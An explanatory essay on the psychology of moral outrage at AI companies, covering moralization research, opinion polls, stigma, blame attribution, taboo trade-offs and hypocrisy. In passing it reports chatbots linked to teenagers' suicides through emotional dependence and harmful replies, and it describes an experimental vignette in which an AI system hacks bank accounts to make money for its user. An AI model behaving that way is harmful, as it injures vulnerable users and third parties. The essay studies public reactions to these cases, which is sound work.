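# Moral outrage at AI companies: how it arises and when it is warranted

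## What moralization is and how it reached AI companies

Moral outrage at AI companies is anger based on the belief that firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train and release advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, are doing wrong. People who feel it go beyond worrying about the technology and blame the companies and often their staff, and some also blame the research meant to make AI safe. Some people think much of this anger rests on mistakes, while others think the companies deserve it. Some campaigners want to use it to slow AI down.

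Psychologists have a name for the change of mind that makes such anger possible. *Moralization* is the process by which people come to judge as right or wrong something they once treated as a matter of taste or prudence. (Philosophers of technology also write of "moralizing technology", by which they mean designing devices that steer their users' conduct, as a speed bump does, and that is a different idea.)

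### Smoking and meat

Research on moralization starts from the psychologist Paul Rozin's work in the 1990s. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) describes it as the conversion of preferences into values, either in one person or across a culture. Its clearest American example is smoking, which was considered a personal habit until the debate over passive smoking gave people grounds to think that smokers harmed others. Once smoking became a moral issue, governments and employers could restrict it, and bystanders felt entitled to reprimand smokers. Rozin and his co-authors suspected that even the ash and butts had become more disgusting. Moralization can also reverse, and they thought Americans were ceasing to moralize divorce and marijuana.

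Two years later, in *The Process of Moralization*, Rozin listed what tends to happen once an issue has become moral. Governments and institutions pay it more attention, and scientists are encouraged to do research that supports the new view. People feel entitled to censure offenders. Parents pass the attitude on to their children more reliably than they would pass on a taste. People look for more reasons to hold the view they already hold, and in at least some cases they also come to feel disgust. They can also feel anger, contempt, guilt and shame, which are the emotions people feel when someone violates a value. Rozin also thought moralization was more likely when the offending thing harms children, or when people associate it with a group they already look down on.

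People who moralize an issue tend to look for more reasons to support their view. Someone who has decided that eating meat is wrong tends to pick up arguments about health, waste and the environment as well, whereas someone who just dislikes olives does not collect arguments against them. So when a critic of AI offers eight objections, the number may partly reflect how strongly the critic has moralized the issue, though that does not make any of the objections false.

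Rozin and his colleagues had some data to support this. In 1987 they collected questionnaires from 119 people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. They excluded those who kept kosher, because their reasons were religious, which left 103. They then compared 36 who had started for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had started for their health. The moral group agreed more strongly with a list of 20 reasons for avoiding meat (67.7 points out of 100, against 57.7). Seven of those reasons were themselves moral or ecological, which favored the moral group, so the researchers also counted only the reasons that were neither moral nor about health. The moral group still agreed more strongly, though the gap was smaller. It also rejected a wider range of animal foods and found meat more disgusting. The researchers had predicted that the moral group would also dislike the taste of meat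 more, but the difference was not significant. The sample was small and came from around one campus. Because everyone answered only once, the researchers could not tell whether the moral reasons produced the disgust or the other way round.

### How an issue becomes a moral one

The end state of moralization is *moral conviction*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's term for an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference. In *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019) summarize how such attitudes differ from others. People experience them as facts, like two plus two making four. They expect everyone to share them, whatever the local custom, and suspect the character of those who don't. They are also more willing to protest and boycott over them, and less willing to compromise. Researchers measure moral conviction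 by asking people directly, for instance how far their position reflects their "core moral beliefs and convictions". Moral conviction is distinct from strength of opinion. Two neighbours may oppose a data center equally strongly, one because of the electricity bill and the other because she thinks building it is wrong, but only the second has a moral conviction.

Feinberg and his colleagues propose a *push-pull model* of how people come to moralize an issue. The process begins when a person meets something morally charged, such as a video, a news report or a conversation. Emotions such as guilt, disgust and anger then push them toward moralizing the issue. So does what Rozin had named *moral piggybacking*, in which the person connects the new issue to a principle they already hold, as when someone who believes killing is wrong comes to see meat as a case of killing. The person is pulled the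 other way by the pleasures they would have to give up, the pressure to conform, their excuses for what they already do, and resentment at being lectured. They settle somewhere on a scale from "not a moral matter" to "entirely a moral matter", and the next video or conversation starts the process again from that point.

The researchers tested the model in three studies that followed people over time. In the first, 611 students in an introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto filled in at least one of three questionnaires across a semester, while their professor kept returning to animal suffering. The emotions students felt about eating meat at one point predicted how far they moralized it about six weeks later. Among students who answered all three questionnaires, 48 came to moralize meat more, 40 had moralized it from the start and 47 barely changed. For the other two studies,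 the researchers made a month-long mini-course of distressing videos. Emotion and piggybacking were again the main predictors of moralization. In the third study, which took only frequent meat-eaters who saw no moral issue in it, the belief that animals suffer appeared to affect moralization mainly through those two routes. But in both mini-courses more people moved away from the moral view than toward it, so a heavy-handed moral appeal seems to harden more people against a view than it persuades.

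That result about suffering fits a broader conclusion in *Attitude Moralization*, a review of two experiments and a field study, that moralization is "probably not intuitive or rooted in perceptions of harm". Even for smoking, a survey by Rozin and Singh, described by Feinberg and colleagues, found that disgust predicted the view that smoking is immoral better than the belief that it is harmful did. Hostility can also come before moralization. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, voters who felt hostile toward the candidate they opposed were more likely to have turned that opposition into a moral conviction a month later.

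None of these studies concerned technology, and meat is in some ways a special case, but Feinberg and his colleagues expect the same process to apply to other issues. If they are right, telling people that AI is dangerous will not be enough to make them see it as wrong. People would also need to react to it emotionally or connect it to a principle, such as not taking other people's work. Those who find a chatbot useful every day have a reason to resist seeing AI as wrong, much as people who enjoy steak have a reason to resist seeing meat that way.

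### Outrage and stigma

*Moral outrage* is anger at a perceived wrong that moves people to blame, shame or punish whoever they hold responsible. *Stigma* is a mark of disgrace that attaches to a person, company or occupation as a whole rather than to a single act. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik (2022), in *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, trace both to moralization and illustrate stigma with tuberculosis. After doctors learned in the 1880s that the disease was contagious, health campaigners began to preach against spitting and careless coughing in the language of salvation and crusade. Some of this was reasonable, since contagious people have duties to others. But the condemnation shifted from people's behavior to the people who had the disease, and it fell hardest on the poor, whose housing made infection likely. The stigma persists in many countries and still keeps patients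 from seeking care. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik call moralization *mismoralization* when nobody can justify it after examining the relevant facts and moral concepts.

### What the polls measure

By late 2026, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively on nearly every question pollsters asked. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that selected respondents at random. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally both. In 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 37% were more concerned. Among adults under 30, 55% are now more concerned, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking (Euronews, 2026).

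The gap between negative and positive views of AI is narrower when a poll offers no middle answer. In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Nearly all the strong views were negative, with 17% answering "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". On specific dangers, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The same people split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

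In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

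Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) breaks the pattern of the other polls. It found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Part of the difference from the other polls surely comes from the question, since a person can feel favourable toward a product and still think it is moving too fast. The shift within a month is more telling. People do not usually change their moral convictions that quickly, so many of these opinions are probably loosely held.

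AI companies and their leaders poll worse than the technology. In November, 33% of Americans had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, fewer than for any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. In Britain, three in five people are not fans of the AI giants (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*), but Britons dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more (YouGov, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*).

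People who are morally outraged think that someone has done wrong, know roughly who, and want them to answer for it. None of these survey questions tests for all of that, so the results don't show that the public is in moral revolt. Concern is an attitude toward a risk. "Bad for society" is a judgement about effects, which people could also make about a hurricane. An answer of "too fast" may reflect only prudence. Distrust is closer to outrage, but when YouGov asked Americans in November "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026)), a respondent could give a low rating without having any particular wrong in mind. Psychologists have, however, begun to measure separately how far people moralize AI.

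The limited indirect evidence suggests that most negative opinion of AI is milder than moral outrage. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Outrage also needs a target, and in Navigator's October survey 65% of Americans did not know who Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was, and 83% did not know Dario Amodei of Anthropic. (Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are well known and widely disliked, but they were famous before the AI boom, and some of the dislike must have other causes.) People who object to something on moral grounds generally avoid it, as moral vegetarians avoid meat, but more than half of Americans use AI every week, and about a third of those who view it unfavourably report using it too. The outraged are more likely to be found among the 17% who call AI extremely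 bad for society, but even that figure measures how strongly people feel, not whether they see it as a question of right and wrong.

Open protest has still grown, from labour disputes into marches against AI itself. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 Hollywood screenwriters and actors went on strike, partly from fear that AI would replace them. A year later, California nurses struck over "untested" AI in hospitals (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026, the month in which leaders of the AI companies themselves called for a slowdown, about two dozen people held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a hostile commentary, describes protests that month in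 San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington, and in Poland. Organizers in Vancouver called a march for October 3, which they billed as an international day of protest against AI (Ecosocialists Vancouver, *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*). On November 21 a rally by PauseAI, a group that wants a moratorium on advanced AI, drew around 1,000 people. On December 5 hundreds marched through central London with the environmental movement Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug UK. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that giant satirical heads of Musk and Zuckerberg were at the front of the London march.

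## How condemnation of a technology spreads to the companies that make it

A person can think AI is wrong without blaming anyone in particular. They have to draw several more conclusions to become angry at OpenAI, and then to disapprove of a neighbor who works there. Some of these conclusions may follow from evidence, while others rest only on association.

Adam, an American teenager, became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, told it about his suicidal thoughts, and took his own life in 2025. His family blames the chatbot, and a lawsuit against OpenAI, the chatbot's maker, is in court. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe his death alongside that of another teenager, Setzer, who died in 2024 after forming a similar attachment to a Character.AI chatbot.

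### From a harm to someone who caused it

The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that people judge acts against a simple template, in which an agent who can think and choose harms a victim who can suffer. The more closely an act matches the template, the more wrong it seems. People also use the template in reverse, looking for an agent to blame when they see suffering. *Attitude Moralization* concludes that moralization is probably not rooted in perceptions of harm, which is in some tension with Gray's account. But that review was about how an issue becomes moral, and Gray's template may still describe whom people blame once somebody has been hurt.

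With AI it is less obvious who the agent is. Carro and Lagnado gave British and American adults a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first experiment rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A later experiment with 159 people added the company that developed the system. In one version, the company's tests showed that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company never ran the tests. Participants judged the company to be a major cause of the losses in both versions, even though it was only indirectly involved in the hacking. Adding the company also lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

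So people trace harm back to the company, at least when they know the company was careless. Both versions of the story described a developer that had done something wrong. Without a version in which the developer tested its system properly and still missed the fault, the experiment can't separate blame for negligence from blame for building the system at all.

In Adam's case, extending condemnation from ChatGPT to OpenAI is reasonable, because how a chatbot behaves depends largely on its maker's choices about training, testing and release. But the condemnation is warranted only if the chatbot's replies contributed to his death and OpenAI could have foreseen the danger and reduced it. Someone who has heard only that a boy who died had been using ChatGPT does not know whether either is true.

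### Why companies attract anger

Companies fit the role of agent in Gray's template much better than the role of victim. In four experiments reported in *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015), participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. As a result, companies drew anger when they did wrong but little sympathy when they were wronged, and the difference in sympathy depended on how much participants thought a company could feel. Senior executives saw companies as more capable of feeling than other people did, as did participants who read a description of Google that made it seem human.

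If that holds for AI companies, the public will be quicker to notice what they do to others than to care about what others do to them. One apparent exception is the support Anthropic received when the Pentagon tried to label it a "supply chain risk". *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play* (Dobrygowski, 2026) recounts how an unlikely coalition of technology companies, AI researchers and theologians took Anthropic's side. But they were supporting its stand against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which doesn't require feeling sorry for the company.

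Anger at a company can also be unsatisfying, because people often want a wrongdoer to suffer in return and a company seems unable to. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* argues that CEOs make organizations seem to have feelings, which makes punishing them more satisfying and their apologies more effective. This may be part of the reason the marchers in London had giant heads of Musk and Zuckerberg rather than company logos.

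*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that jurors studied by Valerie Hans held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. A higher standard is not in itself a prejudice, because a company that releases a product to millions of people has more money, expertise and warning than any one of its users.

Attitudes to profit are harder to defend. Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) argue in *Anti-Profit Beliefs* that people easily see how profit can reward a firm for harming others but overlook how it can reward a firm for helping them. The Rotterdam School of Management reports that in their first two studies, the more profit people thought a Fortune 500 company or an industry made, the more harmful to society they thought it was. In an article reposted by NextBillion as *People Think Companies Can’t Do Good and Make Money*, the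 researchers add that Americans they surveyed expected harmful business practices to increase profits. The Acton Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the results of three later experiments, in which prompting participants to think carefully about a firm's long-run incentives weakened their suspicion of profit, but prompting them to think about the short run made no difference.

These experiments suggest that some of the suspicion arises because people don't think past the first sale. The conclusion that people judge profitable firms too harshly also depends on the claim that firms in competitive markets mostly make money by being useful. That argument is good for customers, who can leave, but weaker for people who never chose to be customers. An illustrator who objects that a company trained its model on her drawings, for example, has no business to take elsewhere.

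Some people will say that OpenAI put money ahead of Adam's safety. Records showing that managers delayed a safeguard to avoid losing users would support that claim. Selling subscriptions isn't evidence for it, since companies that make seat belts also charge for their products.

### From one company to the industry

Hudson (2008), in *Against all odds*, distinguishes *event stigma*, which follows a particular episode, from *core stigma*, which attaches to what an organization routinely does in order to exist. A firm stigmatized for going bankrupt can recover by paying its debts and replacing its managers, but a cigarette company has no similar remedy because people object to its selling cigarettes. Core stigma therefore spreads easily to every firm in the same business, and people speak of tobacco, alcohol and gambling together as "sin industries".

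AI companies could face either kind. If people see Adam's death as a failure of ChatGPT's safeguards, OpenAI can improve the safeguards and compensate the family. If they see it as the natural result of selling machines that imitate friendship, no repair will satisfy them, and they will also blame every company with a similar product. Setzer's death gives the second view some support because it involved a different company, but two deaths are far too few to show that the danger is inherent in chatbots. Even if it were, that would not be evidence against a firm whose AI only reads medical scans, and anyone who condemns that firm because of Adam's death is judging it by the label "AI company".

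The tobacco industry took decades to acquire a core stigma. Aranda, Vaara and colleagues (2025), in *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, analyzed 11,007 articles about tobacco that five leading newspapers published between 1980 and 2016. They used software to sort the articles into 50 topics, then read selected articles closely to see who argued what. Until 1992, the two sides argued mainly about whether smoking did harm. From 1993 to 2010 they argued about who was responsible, and after that about new norms. The industry fought back throughout, and the researchers describe the resulting stigma as partial and contested.

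The researchers chose tobacco because it is an extreme case, and newspaper coverage does not always reflect what readers felt. Still, it is informative that critics had to establish the harm before they could successfully blame the companies. Critics of AI are trying to do both at once, and for several of the harms they fear most, such as human extinction, there can be no past cases to cite.

Some firms in a stigmatized industry attract less disapproval than others. In *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* (2012), Jean-Philippe Vergne studied public disapproval of arms makers between 1996 and 2007. He found that firms which also belonged to other categories attracted less disapproval, because those categories drew some attention away from the stigma. These firms also attracted less praise. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed which categories people noticed,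 so people could see the same firm differently after an event it had nothing to do with.

On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make little besides AI, should be more exposed than Google, which also runs a search engine and a map service. But another line of business helps a company only if people think well of that business. Dobrygowski describes distrust of AI as part of a longer loss of trust in technology companies, especially social media companies, and says people can trace past failures to the "bad decisions and permissiveness" of Silicon Valley's culture. Owning Facebook may therefore not protect Meta. A company's own record is fair evidence of how it will behave with AI, and much stronger evidence than the record of another Silicon Valley company.

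Arms makers act as if stigma spreads between firms. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* found that they became more likely to sell off arms businesses after the media attacked either them or their peers. A company that makes only AI would have no other business left if it did the same.

### From the company to its staff

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term *courtesy stigma* for the disgrace that people acquire through their connection with someone who is already stigmatized. Neighbors may avoid the wife of a psychiatric patient or the daughter of a convict, even though she has done nothing wrong.

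Businesses can pass stigma on in a similar way. *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, a study of men's bathhouses in the United States, describes how the owners worked to shield their customers, suppliers and even regulators from it, with different strategies depending on how hostile the surroundings were. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, angry drivers boycotted BP gas stations, most of which belonged to independent owners who had no part in drilling the well. (The psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicts that stigma on AI companies will likewise reach their suppliers and investors.)

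Unlike a convict's daughter, employees of an AI company chose their association with it and help it do what it does. That gives people some grounds for holding them responsible, but the strength of those grounds varies greatly with what each employee contributed, what they knew, and whether they could have changed the outcome. Courtesy stigma attaches to employees regardless of these differences.

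Suppose OpenAI did act wrongly in Adam's case. An executive who had read warnings about suicidal users and approved the product anyway would deserve a large share of the blame. An engineer who worked on the chatbot's tone might deserve some. The accountant who processed the payroll would deserve very little, and a researcher who spent the year trying to make the chatbot respond better to people in distress might deserve thanks. (Some critics also condemn safety researchers, for reasons beyond guilt by association.) A neighbor who thinks less of all four because of where they work is making a milder version of the same mistake as the drivers who boycotted the gas stations.

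None of the studies described here measured how people treat AI companies' staff, so this last step is an inference from what is known about other stigmas.

### What weakens the blame

People tend to be less outraged when a machine does something wrong than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener kept rating female applicants lower. Half the participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and half that it was a self-learning algorithm. Among the 770 Americans in the main analysis, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the person and 61 for the algorithm, a moderate difference (d = 0.42, where d is the gap measured in standard deviations). An initial sample of 240 had shown no significant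 difference, so the researchers recruited more people. They also found the effect in five further studies, with d ranging from 0.26 in a British sample of about 1,500 to 0.80 in a sample of 122.

The researchers attribute the difference in outrage to perceived motive. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for that.

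That was outrage at the discrimination, though, and using an algorithm protected the company itself less. In a third study, the researchers asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company before telling them about any discrimination. Outrage was already higher when the company used an algorithm (24) than when it used a specialist (11). After participants learned of the discrimination, it rose to 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist, and the difference was not significant. Using an algorithm therefore didn't reduce outrage at the company, perhaps because people already disapproved of its using one. A fourth study, which asked people to compare two companies side by side, did find slightly less condemnation of the one with the algorithm.

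People's outrage at an algorithm also depends on what they know about its makers. In a study with 783 participants, those who read that the programmers worked for a company known for mistreating women were as outraged as people who had read about a human screener. Outrage was much lower when the company was known for treating women equally (d = 0.79). One sensible reason is that sexist programmers may build their sexism into what they make. A less sensible reason is that an algorithm may pick up its makers' bad name, much as people refuse to wear a shirt that Hitler once wore, a comparison Bigman and colleagues draw from Rozin's earlier work. If so, condemnation can spread in both directions, and people who already despise an AI company will be angrier at whatever its products do.

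In the last of the eight studies, 225 men rated the company's legal liability for intentional discrimination at 49 when an algorithm had done the screening and 67 when a person had (d = 0.61). This difference is hard to call a bias, because the question was about intent and an algorithm may have none. All eight studies were also about hiring, where prejudice is the obvious motive to look for, whereas the complaint by Adam's family about ChatGPT is about carelessness.

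Blame that people put on a machine can also shift to the wrong human. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a chatbot that leaked an unpublished manuscript. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

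One juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the company had put the AI into use. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Part of that is arithmetic, because the shares must add up to 100% and removing the AI leaves more to divide among the others. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure fell to 27%. Even that minority is enough to show that anger at "the AI" does not automatically become anger at the company behind it.

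The size of the organizations involved also weakens blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In 1980 he examined the excuses available to government officials, who can say that someone else would have done it anyway, that they only gave advice, that they meant well, that they did not know, or that they had no choice. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the problem to computing, where people can also blame the computer.

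AI developers can use all of these excuses. An engineer can say that a rival would have released the same product within months, that she worked on only one component, or that nobody can predict what a large model will do. Having worked on only one component reduces her share of the responsibility, but a model's unpredictability is a poor excuse for releasing it untested. If a rival would have released the same product, that shows at most that her refusal would have changed little, not that she did nothing wrong.

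*Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on earlier studies in which researchers asked developers about their own responsibility. Many thought their responsibility went beyond their job description, but they lacked a professional community that could examine their choices and workplaces where they could act on their doubts. An engineer at an AI company may therefore have objected to a release and lost the argument. People outside the company usually have no way of knowing this because they don't see the meetings that led to the product, so they tend to blame either everyone who works there or no one in particular.

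## Why the safety work of AI companies is condemned

Outsiders often learn about an AI company's decisions through its safety practices, such as the test results it publishes, the limits it puts on users and the warnings its executives give. Researchers have found several situations in which precautions or good deeds make people angrier, though one would expect them to earn a company some credit.

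None of their experiments involved AI developers, so applying the results to AI companies takes some guesswork. Suppose a company tests a chatbot before release and finds that it gives suicidal users a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. Fixing the fault would take three months. The company has to decide whether to delay the release, how to test a fix, and what to tell the public.

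### Weighing lives against money

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and six people in it were severely burned. The victims' lawyers used an old internal memo in which GM had put a dollar value on deaths from fuel fires. They said that placing the fuel tank more safely would have cost $8.59 per car, and that GM had put the benefit at less than $2.50. One juror told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

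The economist Kip Viscusi suspected that juries were punishing companies partly for comparing the cost of safety with the lives it would save. He tested this in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A better design would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) gives the results of this study and of a sequel he ran with 206 more people.

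| What the company had done | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No analysis; it thought the risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed the cost, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Weighed the cost, valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis, which the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
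| Weighed the cost, and explained how such analyses had improved its cars (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly faced the largest award. It used $3 million per life, the same figure as federal road-safety regulators at the time, and by that standard the better design was not worth its cost. Viscusi thinks the figure acted as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to get the company's attention felt they had to award more than that. Explaining why companies do such analyses lowered the median award, but only to the level for a company that had done no analysis.

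The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts the results but doubts that they necessarily show a bias. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he suggests they may partly reflect "a more fundamental clash of values" between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. Viscusi had attributed the results to hindsight, but MacCoun points out that all the participants knew the outcome, so hindsight can't easily explain why they treated the versions differently.

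MacCoun has a good point about the first two rows of the table. A company that expects ten deaths and goes ahead knows more than one that believes the risk is small, and people generally think knowledge makes a wrong worse. But that doesn't explain the jump from $3.5 million to $10 million. Both of those companies knew about the deaths, and the one that paid more had taken them more seriously.

GM deserved criticism for getting its calculation badly wrong, which was a better complaint than the one the juror in the real trial gave to Reuters. Viscusi calculated that GM had valued a life at about a thirty-fifth of what economists would have recommended by the time of the trial. With the economists' figure, moving the tank would have brought about $77 of benefit per car at a cost of $8.59. Nobody could have known about the error if GM had never written the calculation down.

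Philip Tetlock's work on *taboo trade-offs* helps explain why such sums offend people. A taboo trade-off exchanges something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people responded to these trade-offs with moral outrage and with "cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm the threatened value.

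In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant. In some versions the alternative was to save another child, which Tetlock calls a *tragic trade-off* because both sides are sacred. In others the alternative was to save the hospital money. Participants thought better of a director who agonized over choosing between two children, but worse of one who agonized over choosing between a child and money, even if he paid for the transplant.

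The chatbot company is in the second director's position. If its managers spend weeks debating whether one dangerous answer in 10,000 justifies a three-month delay, the records of their debate will look worse than a quick decision, even if they decide to wait. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, adds that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. The company might say that its engineers could fix either this fault or a more dangerous one, but not both. That would be fair if the second fault existed, but evasive if the managers were only worried about the launch date.

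### Doing good for profit

AI companies sell the same products they are trying to make safe, so their safety work nearly always serves their own interests too. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) found that people can judge a good deed with a selfish motive more harshly than a selfish act that does no good. In the first experiment, with 162 adults, some read about a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who worked there. They rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9. Others read the same story set in a coffee shop instead of a shelter, and rated him 5.62. A third group read both stories and rated the two men about equally.

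Newman and Cain attribute this to what people compare the act with. When a man volunteers at a shelter for a selfish reason, people compare him with someone who volunteers out of kindness, and he falls short. When he helps at a coffee shop instead, they don't consider that he could have helped at a shelter. In another experiment, 145 people rated a businessman who wanted more customers. He scored 5.70 if he gave millions to charity to attract them and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising. When Newman and Cain reminded some participants that he could have chosen the other option, the order reversed, with 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising.

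Their most realistic test used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight diseases such as AIDS. Among 206 adults, those who read that Gap kept the other half liked the company less (5.16) than those who read nothing about the campaign (5.74), but the two groups rated it about equally moral (5.93 and 5.86). Those who read about the campaign with no mention of Gap's profit rated the company more moral (7.12).

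If people judge AI companies in the same way, they will tend to compare a company that talks about safety while selling subscriptions with an imaginary one that does safety research without making money from it. They won't make that comparison for a rival that never mentions safety. A defender of the first company will say it should be compared with the rival, which is reasonable if someone would have built equally powerful AI anyway. But a critic may think the company's reputation for safety helped it attract money and staff, and so sped up the whole industry. On that view, the right comparison is with a world without the company, so pointing to a worse rival doesn't answer the criticism.

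### Condemning what one also does

An executive who calls the race to build AI dangerous while taking part in it looks like a hypocrite. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of others sends a false signal about their own behavior. A cheater who condemns cheating leads others to think she doesn't cheat, and she gains a reputation she hasn't earned.

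The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies of why people dislike hypocrites. In the first, 619 people judged characters in stories about doping, exam cheating, a missed deadline and infidelity. They thought better of a character who condemned the bad behavior, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In another study, participants thought worse of someone who condemned illegal music downloading but secretly did it than of someone who did it and denied it.

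Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it, much less harshly than other hypocrites. They thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to a different wrong didn't help. By this account, an AI executive could avoid the extra blame for hypocrisy by saying openly that his company is adding to the danger he describes, though he would still face whatever blame he deserves for adding to it.

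In practice executives usually say something more complicated, for instance that building dangerous AI is acceptable if a careful company does it. Later research by Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) on people's stances toward honesty suggests that audiences may react badly to this. In a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers call hypocrisy damaging but "admission to moral nuance" even worse. An executive who says the act is sometimes right may be giving his real view, but audiences find this harder to accept than the position of an honest hypocrite, who still says the act is wrong.

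### Testing on people

The chatbot company could test a fix by giving one safeguard to half its users and a different one to the other half, then comparing the results. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants and finds that people often dislike such experiments even when they would accept either option for everybody. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants gave 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 to putting them on posters, but only 2.74 to an experiment to find out which worked better.

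Some participants complained that the patients had not consented. Across four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Yet the hospital acted without asking anyone in both cases.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that serves either a dairy dessert or a peanut one, even though none of them minds experiments. When the researchers reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios to allow for objections to the individual options, the aversion disappeared.

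In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues responded by showing 1,955 people all the options and comparing each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they liked less. In four of five scenarios, people on average still rated the experiment lower. The exception was the design of self-driving cars, the scenario closest to AI, where 42% ranked the experiment best. Even there, 16% objected to the experiment but to neither policy.

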